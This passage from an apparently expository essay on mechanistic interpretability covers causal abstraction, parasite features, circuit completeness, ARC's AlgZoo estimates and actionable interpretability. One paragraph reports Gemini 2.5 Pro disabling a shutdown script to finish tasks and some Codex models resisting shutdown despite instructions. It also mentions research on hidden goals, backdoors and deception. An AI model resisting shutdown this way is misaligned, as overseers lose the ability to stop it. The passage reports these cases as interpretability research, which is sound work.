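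Some explanations may differ only on the surface, and then it makes sense to treat them as one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method compares two networks without requiring either explanation to be stated. It makes variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, then checks whether the network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or those of the other network. The score is close to 1 if each is closer about half the time, and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

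Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers built by hand to judge whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list first, and two used counting to find duplicates. Pairs of different sorting designs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting design averaged 0.01. Sun and Toneva also compared language models on a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. Pythia models scored 0.73 when compared with each other, GPT-2 models scored 0.92, and comparisons between the two families scored 0.13, which fits earlier findings from studying the circuits.

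For language models, though, someone must find a circuit before they can know which parts lie outside it, and that circuit may not be unique. The method also wouldn't merge the two XOR circuits, which aren't equivalent because a network can contain either one without the other.

### Freedom in the mapping

Interchange scores also depend on how researchers translate activations into variables. Usually the translation only rotates the activation space, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions. Causal abstraction, the general theory behind the method, doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any reversible translation, any network that solves a task counts as running any algorithm for it.

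The proof makes fairly mild assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must have, for each possible output, some pattern of activations that leads to it. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The translation itself can then do the algorithm's computation. Because each input produces its own activations, the translation can in effect look up which input the network received, calculate the algorithm's variable, and store the result in one coordinate. After a researcher replaces that coordinate with its value from another run, the translation has to turn everything back into activations, and it can return a pattern that leads the network to the answer the algorithm predicts. The swap has the right effect even if the network never calculated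 the variable. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry about computers in general, that on a loose enough definition of running a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program.

This matters in practice because Sutter and colleagues found such translations, by training small reversible networks to act as them. In their main language task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to somebody. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear translations got perfect or nearly perfect scores on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the model they followed through training, rotations came close to a perfect score only at the end.

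In another task, a small network compared pairs of inputs. Certain variables seemed harder to find in the third layer when the translations were rotations, but this difference disappeared when the translations were non-linear. Where a network appears to compute something may therefore depend partly on the type of translation used.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a translation that works on new cases. When the training and test sentences used different names, the translation failed on the new names, as a lookup table would. In the comparison task, an algorithm that began by copying the first input stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of translation, apparently because the translating network was too small. Testing on unfamiliar cases is therefore a useful and fairly easy control.

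The most common reply is to restrict the translation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds the restriction into the definition, so that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations. If the class contains only rotations, the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm can easily be false. Simple translations also make some sense as a default, because later parts of a network can easily read information stored along a direction. But researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, and allowing only rotations would misdescribe them. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

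Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026) that rotations can go wrong too. In their thought experiment, a language model has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect any output. With invented numbers, suppose the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the extra neuron is −2 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman". Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees describes each state, apart from scale, by the sum and difference of the two values.

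| State | Gender | Number | Sum | Gender minus number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| "The man", with the sum from "the woman" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

After the swap, the number has changed from −1 to 1 and the model writes "are", as though it used the subject's gender to choose the verb. This claim is absurd, and the model's ordinary outputs refute it, because the model writes "is" after "the woman". But a more plausible feature could easily fool people. Sutter and colleagues call this kind of feature a parasite feature, and their experiments found real examples in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. A good interchange score is necessary for a faithful feature, but not sufficient.

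### Matching claims to evidence

The disconnected neuron also shows why a successful probe proves little about whether the network uses the information. A probe could read the subject's gender from the neuron perfectly, yet deleting the neuron would not change the network's output. Less extreme cases occur in practice. Language models encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a parallel in human vision. Neuroscientists can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

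*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes from the philosophy of representation the view that an internal state represents something only if the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. A probe tests only whether the state carries the information. To check the other two conditions, the developer of the chat model could, for instance, look for cases where the "unfamiliar name" direction becomes active for a famous person and the model then wrongly declines to answer.

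Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Applied to the chat model, the ladder looks roughly like this:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
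|---|---|---|
| Association: activations differ between familiar and unfamiliar names | A probe that beats its controls on new names | Whether the model uses the difference |
| Intervention: changing this direction changes how often the model says "I don't know" | Steering or ablation over many prompts, compared with random changes of the same size | Whether there are other routes, and whether the effect holds on other kinds of prompt |
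| Counterfactual: the model would have named a sport for Ilse Brandvoort if her name had seemed familiar | A rerun of the same prompt with the right change to the activations | Whether the same holds for other people |

Researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. If a description predicts when an SAE latent is active, the two are associated, but researchers can easily mistake the description for the concept the latent represents. Likewise, ablating a circuit shows its effect on the prompts tested, but doesn't rule out that the model could produce the same behaviour in another way.

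The developer can test a counterfactual claim about a neural network by rerunning exactly the same prompt with one thing changed, but it is hard to know which change to the activations amounts to the name "seeming familiar". Joshi and colleagues think that such claims are mostly impossible to verify without controlled supervision. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can learn to separate them using those data alone. The developer has the same problem if every unfamiliar name in the collection also looks foreign.

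Even a clear effect from an intervention doesn't establish what the component does. In an example from Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once because the silencing also disturbs other circuits, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. In neural networks, self-repair can cause the opposite error, making an ablated component look less important than it normally is.

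They advise researchers to state which operation a component is supposed to perform, and to predict from this what should change and what should stay the same. Suppose the "unknown" direction in Gemma works only by weakening the heads that carry facts about a person. Steering with it should then stop the model from naming Serena Williams's sport, but the model should still be able to repeat her name. If the model can't repeat her name either, the direction does more than weaken those heads.

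## Full understanding and how it is measured

A claim about one direction in Gemma can be non-trivial, correct and well tested, and still leave nearly all of Gemma unexplained. Anyone who wants full understanding therefore needs a way to measure how much remains unexplained. Most researchers do this by testing whether a circuit accounts for all of a behaviour. A smaller group tries to work out from the weights alone how well a network will perform, and measures how far the result is from the network's actual performance.

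### Testing whether a circuit is complete

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the model still produces that behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. It is necessary if ablating only the circuit ruins the behaviour. The XOR network with two routes shows why researchers should check both, since each route was sufficient but neither was necessary. A good circuit also shouldn't contain parts it doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) ran statistical tests on published circuits and found that two of them could lose 20 per cent of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

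The results depend on what researchers put in place of the ablated parts. Many use a component's average activation, so the results also depend on which texts they average over. If every prompt asks which sport somebody plays, the average over those prompts still carries the information that the question is about sport, and the circuit doesn't have to work it out. An average over all kinds of text doesn't give the circuit this information.

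Other researchers patch in activations from a partner prompt, which misses whatever the two prompts have in common. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the model must work out whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

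Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a stricter test. Any hypothesis about a circuit implies that some activations are interchangeable, so the researcher swaps them and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the developer of the chat model thinks the state at the end of a name matters only because it records whether the name is familiar. Then the state for Ilse Brandvoort should be interchangeable with the state for any other unfamiliar name, such as an invented chemist's. The developer should also be able to replace all the activations they consider irrelevant with values drawn at random from other texts. If these swaps make the answers worse, the hypothesis has left something out.

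Replacing an ablated component's values with random ones is a harder test to pass than replacing them with an average. Unlike an average, random values change from prompt to prompt, so they will disturb the answer if the component still has any influence on the circuit.

### Two dozen heads, or twelve nodes

In 2022 researchers published a circuit for indirect object identification, the task in which a model has to name the person who receives something. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the circuit contains over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and the researchers didn't try to explain the MLPs. They tested the circuit by replacing ablated parts with averages over the task's own prompts.

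Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to explain. Their models are transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, the program sets most of the weights in each matrix to zero, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons, so the model has less opportunity for superposition.

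The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each task to a fixed standard. They froze everything else at its average over the whole range of training text, a stricter ablation than the one from 2022. At the same standard, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

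One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP layer turns the opening mark into two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The complete circuit is small enough for a person to check all of it, with 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) and 9 edges, which are individual weights.

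The circuit is complete only for this task. It uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes mean the same thing across all the training text.

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold to determine whether the list is nested. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake when the researchers tested it on such lists. They also produced the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched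 bracket in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, although nobody had traced a circuit in them. This is a better result than the one about CLIP and the apple, because the researchers predicted the mistake from the circuit before they saw it.

By 2025, researchers could explain a behaviour with around half a dozen channels and neurons, whereas the 2022 circuit needed more than 1,500 channels. Gao considers the behaviours roughly similar in complexity, but acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because one project explained an existing model and the other built new ones. The new models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier.

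To apply the method to existing models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. The preliminary results are promising. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

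Finding small circuits for chosen tasks also doesn't show that the rest of a sparse model is equally easy to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) checked single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that the zeros are trivially interpretable, but if 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, a score that includes them will be high even if none of the non-zero weights can be explained.

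### A test that everything fails

The circuits in sparse models don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues found that activations that should have been interchangeable were interchangeable on only some tasks. In early experiments, replacing irrelevant parts with random values was also a much harder test for the circuits than replacing them with averages. The researchers argue that averages are a reasonable substitute because an unnatural average value can only matter if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant part, and then it should usually make the circuit look worse. This seems right, but they still say that full confidence would need some version of causal scrubbing.

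Gao goes further, writing that every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics anyone can think of. In one demanding test, for example, researchers would write down when each feature should be active, replace the model's real activations with values calculated from those descriptions, and require the model to work as well as before.

Gao still thinks the field has good feedback. He argues that a field needs metrics on which it can improve, and that even the weaker metrics leave plenty of room for improvement. Researchers can move to stricter ones as they improve. He compares this with AI capabilities research, which has advanced very quickly although nobody has a precise definition of general intelligence. He sees the move from the 2022 circuit to the sparse ones as this kind of progress, since the circuits became simpler while the ablation became stricter.

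I put more weight on one difficulty than Gao does. A metric on which every method scores zero can't rank them, so all the useful feedback comes from weaker metrics. That feedback helps only if methods that do better on the weaker metrics are also closer to passing the strict ones, and the gap between averages and random values suggests that this isn't guaranteed. Gao worries about incentives, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may get a result that looks no more impressive than older ones. He thinks the solution is for the field to value rigour more.

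### Explanations as estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, defines full understanding without mentioning circuits. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, though the worked examples use accuracy, a closely related measure. A mechanistic estimate is one deduced from the structure of the network. Running the network on a thousand random inputs and counting the mistakes also gives an estimate, usually a good one, but doesn't explain why the network makes so few.

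ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a network takes strings of n bits, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all of the hundred strings somebody tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method should give 100/2ⁿ, counting those hundred outputs as 1 and keeping the estimate of 0 for the other strings, because nothing found in the network's structure connects them to the hundred.

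A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. If a network chooses among ten positions, "10 per cent accurate" is a mechanistic estimate that needs no analysis. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways. The practical way is to compare an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. Random sampling is hard to beat. If a network is right 95 per cent of the time, a thousand random inputs are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

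The other is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. A check with two equally likely outcomes counts as one bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2¹¹ chance counts as 11 bits.

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once we have the explanation

ARC calls an understanding full if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Roughly, the explanation should contain no more coincidences than training had to create.

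### Ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (here, weights) that do simple tasks. One of them has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is just the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, so it reads one number at a time and updates a hidden state h, which here consists of two neurons:

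h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

scores = W_oh h₂

ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network's answer is the position with the higher score. W_hi has 2 weights, W_hh has 4 and W_oh has 4.

ARC first rescales the neurons so that W_hi is (+1, −1), which changes none of the outputs. After the first step, one neuron holds x₀ if it is positive and the other holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative. Write the four entries of W_hh as −p and q in the top row and r and −s in the bottom row. In the trained network p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. After the second step the neurons hold

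for positive x₀: ReLU(x₁ − p x₀) and ReLU(r x₀ − x₁)

for negative x₀: ReLU(x₁ − q x₀) and ReLU(s x₀ − x₁)

Let Δ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. The signs in W_oh mean that the first neuron lowers Δ and the second raises it, so Δ = B × (second neuron) − A × (first neuron) for some positive A and B. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. Since each neuron is either on or off, there are only six cases, and in each of them Δ is a linear function:

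| Inputs | Neurons on | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0 and x₁ < p x₀ | Second | B(r x₀ − x₁), positive | Always right |
| x₀ > 0 and p x₀ < x₁ < r x₀ | Both | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ | Nearly always right |
| x₀ > 0 and x₁ > r x₀ | First | A(p x₀ − x₁), negative | Always right |
| x₀ < 0 and x₁ > s x₀ | First | A(q x₀ − x₁), negative | Always right |
| x₀ < 0 and q x₀ < x₁ < s x₀ | Both | (Aq + Bs)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ | Nearly always right |
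| x₀ < 0 and x₁ < q x₀ | Second | B(s x₀ − x₁), positive | Always right |

On a graph with x₀ and x₁ as its axes, each case is a wedge that starts at the origin. All the mistakes are in the two wedges where both neurons are on, because those contain the line x₀ = x₁. There Δ has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The network would switch its answer exactly on that line if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so it switches along a line with a very slightly different slope.

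The error rate follows from the angle between those lines, which is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge, or 1/2,048 in total. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so every direction from the origin is equally likely, and a full circle is 2π radians. The network should therefore be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured. This calculation takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to get the same precision.

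Surprise accounting takes a little longer. ARC checked the signs of all 10 weights and whether each of the four entries of W_hh was larger or smaller than 1, for 14 bits. It then checked which of the two coefficients was larger in each of the four wedges with one neuron on, for 4 bits. The two near-equalities cost 11 bits each. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains afterwards, because the calculation is nearly exact. (The 4 bits may be unnecessary. In those wedges the ratio of the coefficients is just r, p, q or s, which the earlier checks had already compared with 1.)

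ARC considers it plausible that training needed about 40 bits of optimisation too, since it had to make the coefficients nearly equal somehow, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The definition is precise, but nobody has measured the optimisation separately, so that side of the comparison is an educated guess.

ARC also learned from the analysis how to improve the network. If every entry of W_hh and W_oh has size 1, the two troublesome wedges disappear and the network is always right. For the inputs 3 and 5, for example, the hidden state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0), the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly chooses position 0, where the 3 is.

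### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC's next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even at this size, checking it wedge by wedge would take too many steps, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to handle several cases at once. Their estimates are about as efficient as sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" understand the network fully, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They again built a better version by hand, which is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

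The network that ARC could not fully understand has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so listing them would soon take more bits than the weights contain. ARC looked for features instead, and found that two neurons keep track of the largest number so far. One holds the maximum up to the previous number, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. After the network is given 2 and then 5, they hold about 2 and 3. Three more neurons use this pair to compute the maximum with one particular position left out. ARC extended the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which is right 99 per cent of the time.

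But this explains the handmade network rather than the trained one. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of its neurons to handmade ones. The descriptions of the five neurons are also only approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. Above all, nobody could use these findings to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC publicly challenged others to find a mechanistic method that estimates it as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

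Several readers tried to interpret the model. The reply *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)* describes four neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fits their activations very well (R² = 0.992), but the reader hadn't looked at ten of the other neurons. Another reader in the same discussion found that setting all the inputs except the two largest to zero made the network perfectly accurate, and that its hidden state follows a spiral whose angle encodes position.

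Jacob Hilton of ARC asked whether the second reader could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader made some further progress by working out which neurons are on at each step. Once these are known, the network is linear and much easier to analyse. Later in 2026, Hilton wrote that the progress had been fairly marginal, that he remembered no other work on these models in the previous six months, and that the challenge was not much closer to a solution. This is weak evidence of how hard the problem is, because few people seem to have worked on it and AI systems are quickly getting better at such problems.

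ARC has mostly moved to networks with random weights. It hopes to find good estimates for untrained networks first and then update them at each step of training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, follow the distribution of activations through the network without running any inputs. They start with the means and correlations of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them, which gives an estimate of the mean output. For more accuracy they also track higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling over a wide range of compute budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

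The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant. For K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width could then multiply the error by up to 8³ = 512. ARC opened a contest for better methods and encouraged the use of language models. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that a participant wrote with AI help in August 2026, the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, and the best published entries relied on sampling. The top teams had published nothing, so their methods may be quite different.

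The second phase, whose submissions closed on 17 October 2026, used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That returns L/n to 1/64, its value in the successful four-layer experiments.

### Explanations that nobody can follow

ARC would count it as a success if an AI system solved the 432-parameter challenge with a method that no person can follow. It expects the structure of most networks to be too complex for people to understand in full. The explanations it imagines would be written in a formal language, and may be as long as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use them to calculate the estimate. ARC describes its own approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

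On the ability account, nobody in this story understands the network, because the people only have an oracle. The oracle is still better than a second copy of the network. With a copy, they could only learn about the inputs they try, whereas the oracle's estimate comes from reasoning that covers the other inputs too.

An obvious way to cheat is to write the correct accuracy into the explanation and let the algorithm copy it out. To guard against this, ARC requires the same explanation to support good estimates for many randomly chosen versions of the question. This is close to the test that philosophers apply to people, who also have to answer questions they haven't prepared for. I think the result can reasonably be called an explanation, but calling it understanding is misleading unless somebody can learn from it. ARC also seems to want more than good estimates. In its *Algorithmic contribution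 prize guidelines*, it offers separate prizes for methods that improve its understanding, and expresses less interest in opaque code that a language model has optimised.

AlgZoo could describe the maximum-tracking neurons and the spiral, and predict what some changes would do, but it couldn't derive the network's accuracy. That is quite a lot of understanding by the ability standard, but the explanation is still incomplete by ARC's.

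### When completeness matters

The bracket-counting circuit was incomplete by the strictest standards, but it still led researchers to a failure they hadn't seen before. Someone looking for likely mistakes can make predictions from the parts of a network they understand, then test them on the whole model, as Gao and colleagues did.

For rare failures, however, understanding a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the system's structure shows that the conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas estimating the probability of catastrophe directly would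 take about 10¹⁸, which is infeasible.

However, this calculation is correct only if the three conditions are independent. If the explanation misses a single mechanism that triggers all three together, the true probability could be close to one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. An omission that small would hardly affect an estimate of average accuracy. So a developer who wants to know how often the chat model invents facts about athletes can tolerate large gaps in the explanation, but one who wants to rule out a very rare disaster has to show that nothing in the gaps could cause it. Even then, the explanation needs to cover only what could contribute to that disaster, so it could leave out how the model closes its brackets.

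## Usefulness as the test of understanding

A developer who only wants the chat model to stop inventing facts about athletes may not care how complete an explanation is. By a rival standard, people show that they understand a network by what they can do with an explanation of it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. It defines an action as a decision that people make because of the insight and would not have made without it.

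That last condition excludes even some accurate explanations. Suppose the developer accurately traces the whole refusal circuit and then adds "say so if you don't know" to the prompt. If the developer would have tried that sentence anyway, tracing the circuit made no difference to the decision.

### Concreteness and validation

Actionability comes in degrees, and Orgad and colleagues describe it along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps outside interpretability. The published examples below are theirs, and the last column continues the invented case.

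| Concreteness and validation | Published work | The chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | A 2021 account of MLP layers as a memory that looks up values by key | "Familiarity matters, which may help with made-up answers" |
| Concrete but not validated | Proposed ways to check scientific models, so that people can trust their predictions | "Weaken the known-name direction by 30 per cent", with no trial |
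| Concrete and validated | Methods that change a stored fact by editing MLP weights | The same change, with a trial in which it beats a better prompt |

Orgad and colleagues describe no work that is vague but well validated, presumably because an action has to be specified before anyone can test it. A line of research can also move down the table. The 2021 account of MLP layers contained no specific recommendation, but it encouraged other researchers to look for where a model stores facts, and later to edit those facts. Orgad and colleagues therefore regard exploratory work as essential and don't expect every project to be useful immediately.

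They do think researchers have too little reason to try. Journals and conferences can accept a new method that has no application, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

The criteria for success depend on who is acting on the explanation. A developer who changes the model should compare the result with prompting and fine-tuning as well as with other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues call comparing it only with other interpretability methods "grading on a curve". The components in the explanation should cause the behaviour, and the effect should carry over to other prompts and models without harming unrelated abilities. For example, a direction that reduces made-up answers about athletes should also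 reduce them for chemists, and shouldn't make the model worse at arithmetic.

An explanation of a model's diagnosis is useful to doctors mainly if they make better decisions with it than without it. Only experiments with people can test this, and earlier ones suggest that explanations don't reliably help. The explanation also needs to make sense in medical terms and stay much the same across nearly identical cases. Research is useful to regulators if it makes oversight feasible, perhaps by making safety audits possible or monitoring cheaper than a pause in deployment.

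The developer's explanation still has to identify the real causes, but it also has to be useful. Engineers had already made this demand. In 2023 Stephen Casper argued from an engineer's point of view that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools. An engineer won't accept that a latent represents unfamiliar names just because the texts that activate it look that way, and will want to see someone use it to fix or find something. Casper and others later ran a competition in which people used interpretability tools to look for backdoors (hidden triggers) that the organisers had implanted in image classifiers. Orgad and colleagues report that the detection rate reached 49 per cent, well above the rate for methods that only explain a model's behaviour on an existing dataset. The result is modest but easy to interpret, because the organisers knew the right answers.

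### From a distant goal to a task for today

Google DeepMind's interpretability team organizes its projects around the same demand. Its overall aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, to go well. Researchers first choose a "North Star", a step towards that aim, such as being able to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. They can't test this directly because those systems don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task on today's models. For hidden goals, they might train a model organism with a known goal and ask colleagues who haven't been told the goal to discover it.

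A proxy task can include artificial restrictions. People may be unable to judge a superhuman AI's outputs. To prepare for that, researchers could avoid reading the current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. Sometimes no good proxy exists. The team gives the example of future models that reason in vectors instead of words, and thinks it's usually best to wait until such models are available.

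Researchers may also start a project from curiosity instead of a task, preferably in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, but they should set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks. At the end, they look for a task on which their findings make a difference. If they can't find one, they move on or extend the time once.

In both kinds of project, the team recommends starting with the simplest method that might work, which it calls method minimalism. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they never needed to examine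 its activations. The explanation was good enough for Gemini but may not hold for other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

### Tests outside interpretability

The team wants researchers to state their final evidence in terms that don't depend on interpretability. "This latent is causally meaningful, and the texts that activate it are about unfamiliar people" is weak evidence by this standard, because someone has to decide what "causally meaningful" requires, and people read the texts hoping to see a pattern. "Adding this direction makes the model decline to name Serena Williams's sport" is better, because a person who has never heard of latents can check it.

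Such a test can still be about understanding. In one project that the team supervised, researchers compared a base model, trained only to continue text, with a version trained further to reason. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked to reconsider. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued reasonably well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right points. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to choose when to backtrack. At those points, they used a steering vector to make the base model backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. It probably wouldn't have worked if the guess had been badly wrong, so the result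 supports the guess even though nobody needs such a hybrid for its own sake.

A proxy task can therefore be as simple as a prediction that could fail. For instance, a researcher might predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively, or write a misleading input that should fool the model if the explanation is right. This kind of test is close to the ability standard that philosophers use. The North Star is an extra requirement. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that objective tasks help researchers find true insights, but that these aren't necessarily useful.

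### Does success on a task show insight?

The argument for judging understanding by tasks has three premises:

- Researchers easily fool themselves about whether they understand a network.
- Objective tasks expose the mistake.
- Success on a task is evidence of real insight.

Plenty of evidence shows that researchers fool themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* examines methods that can produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks. Google DeepMind's team reports that it spent months reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs without learning much about what they were good for. But researchers can fool themselves about tasks too. The team allows them to choose a task after seeing their findings, and a researcher who tries ten tasks and reports only the one that worked is running many tests without correcting for chance, which is how brain scans once appeared to show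 activity in a dead salmon.

A task exposes a mistaken explanation only if the mistake would make the researcher fail at it. For example, predicting the XOR network's outputs is an objective task, but it would never reveal the second route to a researcher who knows only one, whereas trying to switch the behaviour off would. So a researcher has to identify the plausible rival explanations and choose a task on which they would lead to different results.

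How much success proves depends on how often a wrong explanation would succeed as well. With invented numbers, suppose the developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a direction tracks familiarity, and that steering with it will work 80 per cent of the time if it does. If q is the chance that steering works even though the direction tracks something else, then

P(tracks familiarity, given success) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × q)

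If q is 60 per cent, success raises the developer's confidence only from 30 to 36 per cent. If q is 5 per cent, success raises it to 87 per cent. Google DeepMind has a similar rule for choosing a proxy task, which is that success should change researchers' minds about whether they have made progress.

The "unknown" direction in Gemma is a good example, because the team admits that there are many ways to cheat on that task. Anyone can train a vector to make a model say "I don't know", and its success would reveal almost nothing about how the model handles names. Ferrando and colleagues instead chose their latent without reference to refusals, then found that steering with it changed how often the model refused. This makes the steering result much stronger evidence, since there was little reason to expect a latent chosen on other grounds to change refusals unless the two were connected.

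Failure is harder to interpret. If steering works less well than adding a sentence to the prompt, the developer learns that prompting is the better tool, but the explanation of the direction could still be correct.

### When people optimise for the task

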